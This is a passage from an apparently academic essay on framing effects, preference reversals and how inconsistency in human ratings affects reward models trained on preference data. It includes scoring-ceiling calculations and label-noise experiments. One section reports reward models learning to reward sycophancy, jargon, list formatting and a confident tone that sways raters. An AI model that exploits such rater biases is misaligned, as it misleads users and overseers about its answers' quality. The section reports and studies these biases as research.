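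People who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect, presumably because they already knew what a typical player scores. The same people were as susceptible as anyone else to the wording of a medical question.

This is good evidence that some framing effects are sensible responses to information. This explanation applies best when people have to judge one thing without knowing what is normal. It applies less well to a study of lung cancer treatments that Tversky and Kahneman describe, in which people saw either survival rates or death rates for both surgery and radiation. Of those who read survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read death rates. Experienced doctors were affected as much as patients, although they should have had less to learn from the wording.

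It is also unclear whether the wording of the disease problem gives people any useful information. Sher and McKenzie fully described both programmes to people, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A listener could therefore treat "saved" as a mild recommendation. But these speakers usually described the gamble in terms of both lives and deaths, whereas the standard problem uses the same one-sided wording for both programmes. Sher and McKenzie call their evidence preliminary, and McKenzie and colleagues still consider the question open.

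### When neither option is better

McKenzie and colleagues defend people's differing answers to the disease problem in another way. Description invariance assumes that a rational person's preferences are complete, meaning that, given any two options, they either prefer one or find them exactly equal. McKenzie and colleagues see no good reason why a rational person's preferences must be so precise. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price above which they would no longer buy it.

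Having no preference is different from finding two options exactly equal. If someone found the two programmes exactly equal, saving one more person for certain would settle the choice. Someone who is still torn when the sure programme saves 201 people instead of 200 has no ranking of the two. That person can choose the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other without choosing the worse option.

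In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie trace incomplete rankings to imprecise values and conflicting values. Imprecise values can settle some comparisons and leave others open. Suppose someone thinks one point of safety is worth between two and three points of comfort. A car with 5 points for each is then better than one with 4 for safety and 6 for comfort, because one extra point of comfort doesn't make up for the lost safety. But if the second car has 7.5 for comfort, the person's values don't determine which car is better, because the extra 2.5 points fall within the range they think a point of safety is worth.

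The disease problem may involve a conflict of values. A person can reasonably want both to guarantee that some people survive and to give everyone a chance. Each wording may bring a different one of these aims to mind.

This defence can justify each choice separately, but not always the choices combined. McKenzie and colleagues concede that inconsistent attitudes to risk can lead to a real error, as in the two decisions about money. They suggest that people often protect themselves from such errors by sticking to an arbitrary choice once they have made it. This might help explain why so few people reverse their answer when they see both versions of the disease problem.

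### One act under two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that a reasonable person can knowingly value the same outcome differently under two descriptions. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, whose fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

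Bermúdez argues that people see some reasons for or against an act only when they describe it in a particular way. In a complicated decision, someone who kept to one description would miss reasons that matter. He also thinks redescribing an act can help with self-control. Someone who would rather stay in bed when they think of exercise as a way to get fit may still get up when they think of it as resisting temptation.

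His argument doesn't excuse most answers in framing experiments, and he doesn't claim that it does. Unlike Agamemnon, people in those experiments usually don't notice that the versions are equivalent.

Agamemnon's dilemma may not violate description invariance. Other things being equal, he wants to obey the goddess, and he also wants his daughter to live. These wishes conflict, but he may not yet have ranked the sacrifice as a whole against the alternative.

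A practical objection to answering equivalent wordings differently is that whoever words the question can then steer the choice. Tversky and Kahneman cite a debate about charging customers for the cost of credit-card payments. The card industry asked for the price difference to be called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge, because people are more willing to give up a discount than to pay a surcharge.

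Steering people who rank neither option above the other does them no harm by their own standards, since they would accept either. But it can still matter to others. A government that followed the majority in the 1981 experiment would adopt the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other, so whoever worded the question would in effect make the decision. Even if each person's answer is reasonable, the majority's choice may not be a reliable guide to what the public wants.

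### Preferences formed while answering

A preference can also reverse when the description stays the same and only the way of answering changes. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people tended to choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. This is called a preference reversal.

Suppose someone chooses a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $90, but values the first gamble at $8 and the second at $15. A trader could sell them the second gamble for $14, swap it for the first, which they prefer, and then buy the first back for $8. The person would have lost $6 and would hold neither gamble. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments in which real payoffs did not eliminate such inconsistencies.

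Tversky and Kahneman attribute the unreliable prices to anchoring. When asked for a price, people may start from the prize money and adjust too little for the small chance of winning it. How people were asked to rate AI responses may have had a similar effect, since they sometimes scored informative responses higher but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison.

Slovic and Lichtenstein helped establish the idea that people often construct their preferences while answering. *Information Presentation & Consumer Choice* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, draws the same conclusion from decades of research on how the presentation of information affects choices.

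Constructing a preference while answering is different from misreporting a settled one. Someone who has opposed the death penalty for years may tick the wrong box because the question contains a double negative. Their answer is wrong because it doesn't match the view they already held, and a clearer question would fix it. Someone who has never compared two gambles has no earlier view of them, so neither their choice nor the prices they give can be wrong in this way.

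Averaging the two kinds of answer doesn't help, because the result depends on the researcher's mix of questions. If 70% of people favour the safe gamble when choosing and 30% do when setting prices, the average will be 50% in a survey with equal numbers of each question, and 60% in a survey with three choice questions for every pricing question.

### Would the person defend the difference?

Researchers disagreed about which descriptions were equivalent, so Kahneman and Tversky came to think that the person answering should decide, after considering both versions. This suggests that a practical test would be to show the person both versions together and ask whether they would defend the difference, withdraw one answer, or say they have no view.

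Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who saw their conflicting answers were usually puzzled and wished to avoid the conflict, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that the 1984 paper gave no figures. In two experiments that Deborah Frisch published in 1993, 69% and 47% of the people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently said that the versions should be treated the same. The rest did not consider their different answers an error.

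McKenzie and colleagues found more support for different answers when people rated how lean some ground beef was, described as "85% lean" in one version and "15% fat" in the other. Forty-five percent of people rated the two versions differently, and only 15% changed a rating when they saw the versions side by side. People who had rated the versions differently considered doing so slightly reasonable on average (6.4 on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6), while the others considered it unreasonable (3.3). After everyone had read arguments for both positions, only 2% changed their ratings of the beef.

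Some of these people may have defended their answers to avoid admitting a mistake, so it matters whether the reason they give is about a real difference between the versions.

The test gives different results for three of the inconsistencies found in earlier studies:

| Changed answer | What the person might say on seeing both versions | How to treat the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Would neither "forbid" nor "allow" speeches against democracy | "The government shouldn't ban them, but it shouldn't approve them either." | Keep both, as answers to different questions |
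| Nine years for manslaughter in one format, 60 months in the other | "Nine years is 108 months, so one of these is wrong." | Ask the judge to reconsider the sentence |
| Chooses whichever AI response comes second | "They seem equally good to me." | Record no preference |

The respondent could also withdraw an answer, for example if they had taken "not allow" to mean the same as "forbid". The wording alone doesn't show which applies, so a researcher has to ask.

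A judge who gives different sentences depending on whether the term is set in months or years has no good defence, because the unit changes nothing about the crime or the offender. But the inconsistency doesn't show which sentence is right, and a judge who settles on 84 months as a compromise may still be too harsh or too lenient. It also isn't enough for the judge to be satisfied with the sentence, because the defendant has a right to one that fits the law.

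The rater might withdraw a choice after noticing a factual error in one response. They could also defend the difference if the first response explained a term and so made the second easier to follow. The order would then have a real effect, but someone using the chatbot would normally see only one response, so that effect wouldn't be a reason to train the chatbot to prefer either.

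## Does human inconsistency limit what a model can learn from people?

Inconsistent human answers can limit a model that learns from them in two separate ways. The scoring ceiling is the best score any predictor can reach when researchers mark it against inconsistent answers. The learning ceiling is how close a model can come to the judgments people would stand by, however many of their answers it learns from. Random error lowers the scoring ceiling but has little effect on the learning ceiling if there is enough data. A systematic effect can prevent the model from learning what people would say on reflection, even when it doesn't change the model's score.

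### A perfect predictor that scores 86%

Suppose someone answers yes/no questions and gives their usual answer 86% of the time, about as often as people did on the hard kidney pairs. Two of their answers to the same question agree if both are usual or both are unusual:

0.86² + 0.14² = 76%

The best predictor always gives the person's usual answer, and on average it matches a single new answer 86% of the time. It therefore appears to be wrong on about one question in seven, even though it predicts the person's usual answers perfectly.

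If researchers ask each question five times and take the majority, the result differs from the usual answer only when at least three of the five answers are unusual:

10 × 0.14³ × 0.86² + 5 × 0.14⁴ × 0.86 + 0.14⁵ = 2.2%

Marked against these majorities, the same predictor would score 97.8%. The calculation depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The person keeps the same usual answer throughout | The majority mixes old views with new ones |
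| The 86% applies to every question | The majority of five is wrong more than 2.2% of the time |
| Each answer is independent of the others | People who remember an answer repeat it, so agreement rises above 76% and the majority helps less |
| The predictor can't tell when the person will depart from their usual answer | A predictor that knew the person was tired, for example, might score above 86% |

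The second assumption is the least realistic, because people are much more consistent on easy questions. Suppose they give their usual answer every time on the easy half of the questions and 72% of the time on the hard half. The average and the scoring ceiling are both still 86%, but the majority of five is now wrong on 6.9% of all questions, all of them hard.

Researchers can also work backwards from a model's score. If the model gives the usual answer on a share *a* of the questions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's lapses, then

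score = 0.86*a* + 0.14(1 − *a*)

A score of 80% therefore means the model gives the usual answer about 92% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) makes the related argument that accuracy against combined human labels can be a lower bound on accuracy against the unseen truth. In the formula above, the score is a lower bound whenever the model is right more than half the time.

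The bound can fail if the model makes the same mistakes as the people who mark it. Suppose the wording of the questions has reversed the person's usual answer on 15% of them, compared with what they would stand by after seeing another wording:

| What the predictor gives | Score against single answers | Match with what the person would stand by |
|---|---|---|
| The usual answer under this wording | 86% | 85% |
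| The judgment the person would stand by | 75% | 100% |

The predictor that better represents the person scores 11 points lower. More training data with the same wording would make a model more like the predictor in the first row.

### The ceiling for ratings

When people give ratings, researchers usually measure a model's success by its correlation with them. Random error weakens a correlation, and the correction for attenuation shows by how much:

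observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the predictions × reliability of the ratings)

A model that always gives the same score to the same item has perfectly reliable predictions, so its highest expected correlation with human ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. For the sacrificial dilemmas, where the reliability is 0.66, that correlation is 0.81.

Averaging several ratings raises the ceiling. The formula given earlier for combined survey questions, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, also gives the reliability of an average of several ratings:

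| Ratings averaged | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Both formulas assume that the errors are independent of each other and of the true values.

The ceiling also depends on what counts as error. In the experiment with readers and listeners, a single reader's rating of an AI response had a reliability of 0.24, which puts the ceiling at 0.49. But lasting differences in taste between readers count as error in that figure, so a model given information about who is reading might do better.

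Neither formula detects a systematic effect of wording. Shifting every rating by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged, and a wording that inflates the ratings of particular items can even raise the reliability, because the inflation recurs every time people rate those items.

### Why agreement between people is not a cap

Researchers in language technology long assumed that a model could not agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) looked for the origin of this idea. They found several prominent researchers asserting it, but neither they nor a professional search service found a source that established it. One statement they quote calls agreement "the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance", which is a claim about scoring that is easy to mistake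 for a claim about learning.

Even as a claim about scoring, it is wrong. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question. A predictor that says yes matches 70% of them, but two randomly chosen people agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. In general, if a share s of people say yes, two people agree with probability

s × s + (1 − s) × (1 − s)

This is a weighted average of s and 1 − s, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is the best predictor's score. The predictor and the people score the same only if everyone gives the same answer or opinion is split evenly.

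An agreement rate of 76% is therefore compatible with a range of scoring ceilings. If people give the more common answer to each question 86% of the time, agreement is about 76% and the ceiling is 86%. If people always give the same answer to 52% of the questions and pick between two answers at random on the rest, agreement is also 76% (52% plus half of 48%), but the ceiling is only 76%. The older view is correct only in this extreme case.

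Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between the people who labelled the data. One of the systems detected deception in recordings of real trials. These examples disprove the general rule that agreement between labellers limits a system's performance, but they were not typical. Across all the systems in the analysis, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median performance was 0.64.

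Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the idea with simulations. Two simulated labellers gave yes/no labels to items that differed in a single feature, and were more likely to say yes when the feature's value was higher. Each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model learned from the training labels.

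The researchers measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added "yes" labels. Over 100 simulations, the model's average F1 against the labellers was 0.67, while the labellers' F1 against each other was 0.58. Because the two labellers followed the same rule, the result applies equally to one person who labels the test items twice, so neither agreement between people nor a person's agreement with themselves sets an upper limit on a model's score.

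Richie and colleagues then made the simulations more realistic by varying how erratic the labellers were, how far their thresholds for "yes" differed, whether they used a feature the model lacked, and whether the model itself answered erratically. The model beat the labellers' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions, the model lacked a feature that the labellers used, and in seven it also answered erratically.

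Differences between the labellers increased the model's advantage, because it learned a threshold between the labellers' own thresholds, so it agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other. This makes the result less reassuring for moral questions. A model halfway between two people who disagree about euthanasia may agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other, without representing either view.

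Low agreement still tends to go with low scores. The correlation was 0.48 in the first set of simulations, which may help explain why the belief in a ceiling has lasted. Developers who think they have reached that ceiling may stop improving a model too early.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which consists of comparisons of AI responses. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen preferred response above a randomly chosen rejected one. Every model stayed below 0.74 when given only the text, but adding four measures, such as the response's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84. Those measures came from the text itself, so the lower scores without them were due at least partly to how the models used the text, rather than to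 inconsistent raters alone.

### How inconsistency reveals the strength of a preference

In comparison data, random variation carries information. Someone who picks the same response every time probably has a strong preference, while someone who picks it 55% of the time probably has a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model, which the kidney researchers used, turns this idea into numbers. It gives each response a reward, r, and assumes that

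probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A's share of the choices is p, the gap between the rewards is therefore ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Share choosing A | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.2 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 86% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

The gaps also add up, so the model can be tested. If 73% choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, the gap between A and C should be 2.0, and 88% should choose A over C. If everybody were perfectly consistent, the choices would show the order of the three responses but not how far apart they were.

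Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that standard methods of training chatbots on human preferences rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's choices as probable as possible. Most datasets contain few repeated judgments of the same pair, so the reward model has to estimate the difference in reward between two responses by combining choices from many similar pairs.

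The estimate can mislead if people vary for reasons unrelated to the strength of their preference. Suppose raters pay no attention in 20% of comparisons and pick at random. A response that attentive raters would choose 99% of the time then gets 89% of the choices, and its estimated advantage in log-odds falls from 4.6 to 2.1. For a response that attentive raters would choose 60% of the time, the advantage falls only from 0.41 to 0.32. The responses keep the same ranking, but strong preferences look much weaker than they are.

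Combining different people's choices could also hide strong but opposing preferences behind a reward gap of zero, as with the evenly split votes in Infinity-Chat.

Developers can also ask people how much better one response is than another. Afsharrad and colleagues built a reward model that learns from these graded answers by estimating the reward gap at which people move from "slightly better" to "better". They tested it on RewardBench, where a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score. Their model made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a standard model that used only which response people preferred.

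### When more answers do not help

Random error shrinks as the answers accumulate, provided that it is unrelated to anything the model can see. This condition fails in several ways.

The simplest is a wording effect that most raters share. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock, and asks people in one of two ways. These figures are invented:

| Question | Yes | No | What the majority implies |
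|---|---|---|---|
| "Should we forbid the chatbot to explain this?" | 40% | 60% | It should explain |
| "Should we allow the chatbot to explain this?" | 45% | 55% | It should refuse |

If nobody says yes to both, 15% of people say no to both, and they decide the outcome. Asking more people only makes each majority more certain to appear:

| People asked | Chance that most say no to "forbid" | Chance that most say no to "allow" |
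|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 63% |
| 101 | 98% | 84% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A model trained on a million answers to the first question would learn to explain, while one trained on a million answers to the second would learn to refuse. Combining the answers doesn't show which model is right, because the majority then depends on the proportion of each question. To find out, the developer has to ask the 15% what they want the chatbot to do.

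Real questions can also produce opposite majorities, as the disease problem did. The effects of presentation also persist after training, as the single screen's effect did in the tweet-labelling experiment.

Errors can also be correlated across raters without shifting the overall average. Many people may overrate a confident explanation of one subject and underrate a hesitant explanation of another. If each rating has an error variance of σ² and any two raters' errors on the same item have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of the average of n ratings is

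σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

If each rater's typical error is 10 points and the correlation between any two raters' errors is 0.2, the error variance of their average rating is 100 for one rater, 28 for ten and 20.8 for a hundred. Adding more raters never brings it below 20. The average of a hundred such raters is about as accurate as the average of five raters whose errors are independent.

This may be what happened when 25 raters gave the flawed explanation of a linear graph a higher average score than the other one. If a confident tone sways most raters, a reward model can learn to reward the tone. Errors also fail to cancel if the less consistent raters lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this happens with harm ratings, where leaving those raters out changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts.

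On questions where people have no view, the model has no preference to learn. If five people each choose between two answers by tossing a coin, they will split 4–1 or 5–0 in 37.5% of cases, so more than a third of such questions would seem to have a clear winner. Keeping all the votes and collecting many more would correctly bring the estimated reward gap between the two answers close to zero.

People who have no preference between two responses may choose by habit rather than at random. If they tend to choose the second response and the developer shuffles the order, the habit acts as random error, because a reward model that scores each response separately gets no information about its position. But if they tend to choose the longer response, the model will learn to reward length, because length is a property of the response itself.

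### Adding random errors on purpose

Afsharrad and colleagues tested how much random error a reward model can tolerate. They took HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated how much better or worse one response was than another on a scale from −3 to 3, and replaced some of the labels with random ones. They then trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, on this data and measured their accuracy on RewardBench and a similar test, RM-Bench, where guessing would score about 0.50.

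| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

With 25% random labels, performance matched the original on RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by four points. Afsharrad and colleagues' statement that performance matches the original is therefore too broad.

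These percentages need converting before they can be compared with human inconsistency, because a random label often favours the right response. Three of the seven possible labels favour the wrong response, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of the preferences. A person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time reverses 14%, which corresponds to replacing about a third of the labels. Going by the table, adding that much error would lower scores by four to nine points on RewardBench and by less than three on RM-Bench.

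Human inconsistency may do less harm than the errors introduced in the experiment, because people mostly contradict themselves on close comparisons, while the experiment was as likely to corrupt a clear preference as a marginal one. However, the original labels already contained human errors, so the first row doesn't measure what a model could learn from perfectly consistent people.

The experiment also kept the number of labels fixed, so it doesn't test whether more data would undo the damage, though in theory it would. If half the labels are random, the average preference for the better response is half as large, while the scatter stays about the same. Estimating that preference with the same relative precision then takes roughly four times as many labels.

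In another version, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by one step on the scale and called this "systematic shift noise". Even when they moved every label, accuracy on RewardBench was 0.846, slightly above the original. But they moved each label up or down with equal probability, so the changes had no overall direction. A one-step move also can't reverse a preference; it can only strengthen it, weaken it, turn it into a tie or break a tie. The result shows that the model tolerates small random errors in strength, but not that it could tolerate a wording that pushed most raters in the same direction.

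### Lists, jargon and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for effects that have a direction in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied five features of AI responses: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they had a language model rewrite 100 responses to increase it while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair of versions, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of reward models and of language models acting as judges.

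The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. Reward models disagreed with it in over 50% of cases for jargon and vagueness, but in about 15% for lists, which people also liked.

The scoring ceiling applies here as well. If each judge followed the wider public's preference 70% of the time, the majority of a three-judge panel would go against that preference 22% of the time, so even a perfect model would differ from the panel that often. Random error among the judges could explain part of the 39.4%. It can't easily explain rates above 50%, because a model that matched the public's preferences should still match the judges' more often than not.

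Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data to trace the source of the models' preferences. When only one of the two responses used a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, the models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time.

That increase can occur even if the model has learned nothing false. If two responses differ only in formatting and 65.5% of people prefer the list, the most accurate way to predict their choices is to pick the list every time. A modest preference in the data can therefore become a nearly universal one in the model, and training a chatbot to earn high rewards would encourage it to use lists constantly.

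Jargon is a clearer problem, because people liked it less in the controlled pairs than the training data suggested. In ordinary responses, jargon may accompany expertise, which people want, so a reward model trained on those responses could learn to reward jargon itself. Across the five features, the average correlation with preferences in the controlled pairs was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

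Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on examples in which the rejected response had more of the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It dropped by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about five points for lists and four for sycophancy, where the training overcorrected.

This shows that changing the data can change the bias. It is weaker evidence that the original imbalance caused the bias, since the researchers didn't train a model on the same data with the imbalance removed. The original data also combined several datasets, and some of the labels may not have come from people.

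The study provides little evidence about inconsistency within a person, because it didn't measure whether people gave the same answer twice. Someone who always picks the response with a list may simply like lists. To show that a model had learned an inconsistency from people, researchers would need evidence that people's preference for a feature changed between equivalent versions of the task, or that people would abandon that preference on reflection.

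### The same request in other words

Reward models can also change their rankings when the wording changes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 tasks, each with four responses in different styles. For every response, a language model wrote a request that the response would suit best, along with two paraphrases of that request. For example, one request asks for a precise definition of armed robbery for a legal document, while another asks for an explanation that would hold teenagers' attention at a safety workshop.

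Zhou and Li counted a reward model as consistent on a request if it ranked the four responses in exactly the same order for all three wordings. They tested 24 models, including these:

| Model | Chose the better of two responses | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scores each response separately | 69.97% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that ranks all four together | 69.77% | 16.34% |

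The two were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in consistency. No model reached 61%. The standard is strict because four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, and swapping two nearly equal ones counts as a failure. Random rankings would pass about once in 576 attempts.

Wording may not be the only reason for the larger model's low figure. Zhou and Li shuffled the four responses before asking it for a ranking, so the order may also have affected the result. Repeating the same wording with a new shuffle would have shown how much the rankings vary when the wording stays the same. The smaller model doesn't have this problem because it never receives the responses side by side.

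Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. Zhou and Li filtered them by embedding similarity, which was a poor measure of equivalence in the harm ratings. They checked a random 20% of the data by hand.

Language models wrote all the requests and responses, and no people ranked the responses. The test therefore shows that reward models are sensitive to wording, but not that they learned this from people. To test whether they did, researchers could have people rank the same responses under the same paraphrases, then check whether people and models change their rankings on the same requests and in the same direction. Even a match could have another cause, such as a paraphrase that asks for something different.

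## Can people's judgments be made more consistent?

If people's inconsistencies can end up in a reward model, developers have a reason to make human judgments more consistent before training on them. A method is useful if it brings people's answers closer to what they would defend after seeing both versions of a question, but some methods only make the answers match.

### Rating the same cases again

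In the largest of three studies in *Fallible but improvable* (Luptakova, Voorhoeve and Galizzi, 2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. They rated every case twice on a six-point scale. In the first round, people gave the two cases in a pair different ratings 62% of the time.

The 62% figure counts any difference in ratings as inconsistent, even a 4 and a 5. The average gap was about one point across all pairs, and about 1.7 points among the pairs rated differently. Someone answering at random would rate 83% of pairs differently, with an average gap of 1.9 points across all pairs. Some of the 62% is probably random error, since people also change their ratings when they see the same case again. In the earlier study of sacrificial dilemmas, 49% of ratings changed within a week.

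For the second round, the researchers randomly divided people into three groups. One group saw the cases on separate screens again, and another saw both cases in a pair on one screen. People in the third group first saw their own earlier ratings and had to say whether these were consistent, and then saw both cases in a pair on one screen.

| Second round | Gap closed | Gap narrowed | No change | Gap widened | Average fall in a person's inconsistency |
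|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 38% | 18% | 37% | 7% | 23% |
| One screen | 52% | 16% | 25% | 7% | 38% |
| One screen, after the prompt | 51% | 15% | 29% | 5% | 48% |

The middle columns cover only the pairs that began with a gap. For the last column, the researchers added up each person's gaps over all five pairs and calculated the percentage change.

The 38% overstates the effect of the shared screen, because people who saw the cases separately also became more consistent. By the second round, they knew all the cases and had practised using the scale. Some of the first-round gaps were also due to chance and unlikely to recur. These things affected every group, so the separate-screen group is the right baseline. Compared with that group, the shared screen added about 15 percentage points. The difference is statistically reliable but small relative to how much people varied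 (0.27 standard deviations).

Random error can't explain the whole improvement in the baseline group. If it were the only cause, new gaps would have opened in other pairs as old ones closed. But the group's average total gap fell from 5.11 to 3.68 points, or 28%. The table shows a fall of only 23% because it averages each person's percentage change, and a person whose total rises from 1 to 3 counts as a 200% increase, which lowers the average fall.

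The prompt added little, if anything. Its 10-point advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it didn't increase the share of gaps that people closed. People who openly recognised an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some did not, and other people reduced inconsistencies they had never acknowledged.

Making someone's answers more consistent doesn't show that the new judgment is better. Someone who first answered 2 and 5 can become consistent by answering 2 twice or 5 twice, and both changes raise the consistency score equally, even though the verdicts are opposite. People who see two very similar cases together may also guess that the researchers want matching answers.

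Minding Our Way's *You're allowed to be inconsistent* describes a similar risk, which it calls false consistency. In its example, Carol thinks that a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a family should get five years in prison. Asked next about a rich banker who steals $10 million, she is inclined to say about ten years. She says life instead, to be consistent with her first answer, though she may not have reconsidered either case.

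In a stronger test, researchers would ask people to explain the change and then, some weeks later, to rate the cases separately. If people keep their new rating and their reason concerns the case itself, the second look has probably helped. It would also help to ask those who still rated the cases differently whether they saw a relevant difference that the researchers had missed.

### When a side-by-side comparison helps

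Comparing options side by side clearly helps when one option contains everything in the other. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw two sets of dinnerware separately, they judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When people saw the sets together, they preferred the larger one, and probably no one would defend the original ranking.

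In other cases, it is less clear that comparing options improves judgment. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that some features are hard to assess in isolation, so people disregard them when they judge an option alone but may find them decisive when they compare options. He asks whether either way of judging is reliable. A comparison can also make a feature seem important when it hardly matters to someone who will experience only one of the options.

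The same doubt applies to the reversals in *Moral preference reversals*, where comparing two acts probably drew people's attention to how many lives each one saved. The reversals don't show whether people then gave those numbers too much weight, because that is a moral question.

### Asking someone else to look

People may need help to notice their own inconsistencies. In two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people from representative UK samples, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025, *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*) found that people recognized inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments better than in their own. The same was true of non-moral judgments.

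The second experiment tested three explanations. One is that people overlook their own inconsistencies because they want to think well of themselves. This tendency is supposed to weaken when people have to account for their judgments, but varying participants' accountability made no difference. Participants spent longer reviewing other people's answers than their own, but this explained only a small part of the effect.

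The third explanation is that people don't know the reasoning behind someone else's answers, so they mistake a defensible difference for an error. The researchers used low confidence as a sign that people lacked this knowledge, and found no support for the explanation. The test is indirect, because someone can be confident that two answers conflict without knowing why the other person gave them.

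LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025) reports that the researchers see the result as a reason to ask others to scrutinise our moral views. A developer could apply this to ratings by having a colleague flag pairs that seem to conflict and letting the original rater decide whether to change anything. Requiring the two to agree would be riskier, because the rater might defer to a more confident colleague, and the data would then no longer contain the rater's own view.

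### Repeating items and dropping raters

Developers can also change how they collect and combine judgments, without trying to make the judgments themselves more consistent. They can repeat some questions word for word to measure how often people change their answers even when the wording stays the same. If that rate is 20%, about 250 independent repeats are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points.

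Identifying unreliable individuals takes far more repeats. Suppose every rater changes 20% of their answers and each sees ten repeated items. By chance, about 12% of the raters will change at least four answers. A developer who drops them will lose raters who are no worse than the others.

Giving inconsistent raters less weight is gentler than excluding them, but it works well only if consistent and inconsistent raters hold similar views. Suppose half of the raters have a typical random error of 10 points and the other half have one of 20 points. If the two groups agree apart from these errors, the most accurate average gives each steadier rater four times as much weight as each of the others.

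Suppose the steadier raters' lasting view of a response is 40 and the others' is 60. The average view is 50, but the weighted average is 44. With a hundred raters of each kind, weighting reduces the error variance from 1.25 to 0.8 but adds a squared bias of 36.

The most consistent raters may also think about the question differently from other raters. In the five-session kidney study, people with stable answers tended to rely increasingly on one feature, while those with unstable answers kept weighing many. A developer who dropped the people with unstable answers would get more consistent data, but the data would reflect a simpler kind of moral judgment.

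Randomising the order of items is less intrusive, because it spreads out order effects while keeping everyone's answers. But it doesn't make any individual more consistent or show which order brings out the judgment that people would defend.

Some researchers use active learning to get more information from each answer. A program chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers. One such method asks about the two options that are closest under its current model, but people are least consistent when the options are close.

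Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), used simulated people to test two methods that choose each question based on earlier answers. When the simulated preferences changed drastically and the cases had many features, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they relied on outdated answers. When there were few features, one method recovered quickly. It also coped well with errors concentrated on close pairs, the pattern in the kidney experiments. Adaptive questions can therefore save effort, but a developer should repeat some questions to check that the person's priorities haven't changed.

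### What do people want if they follow the default?

Developers can use several wordings of a question and average the answers, but this can distort the result. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that dividing voters evenly between two wordings pulls the result towards 50%.

Suppose 60% of voters would support a proposal under either of two wordings, 10% would oppose it under either, and 30% would support it under one but oppose it under the other. Support is then 90% under one wording and 60% under the other, for an average of 75%. Among voters whose answer doesn't depend on the wording, support is 60 out of 70, or 86%. If the proposal needs 80% to pass, it fails when the two results are averaged but passes when only the consistent voters are counted.

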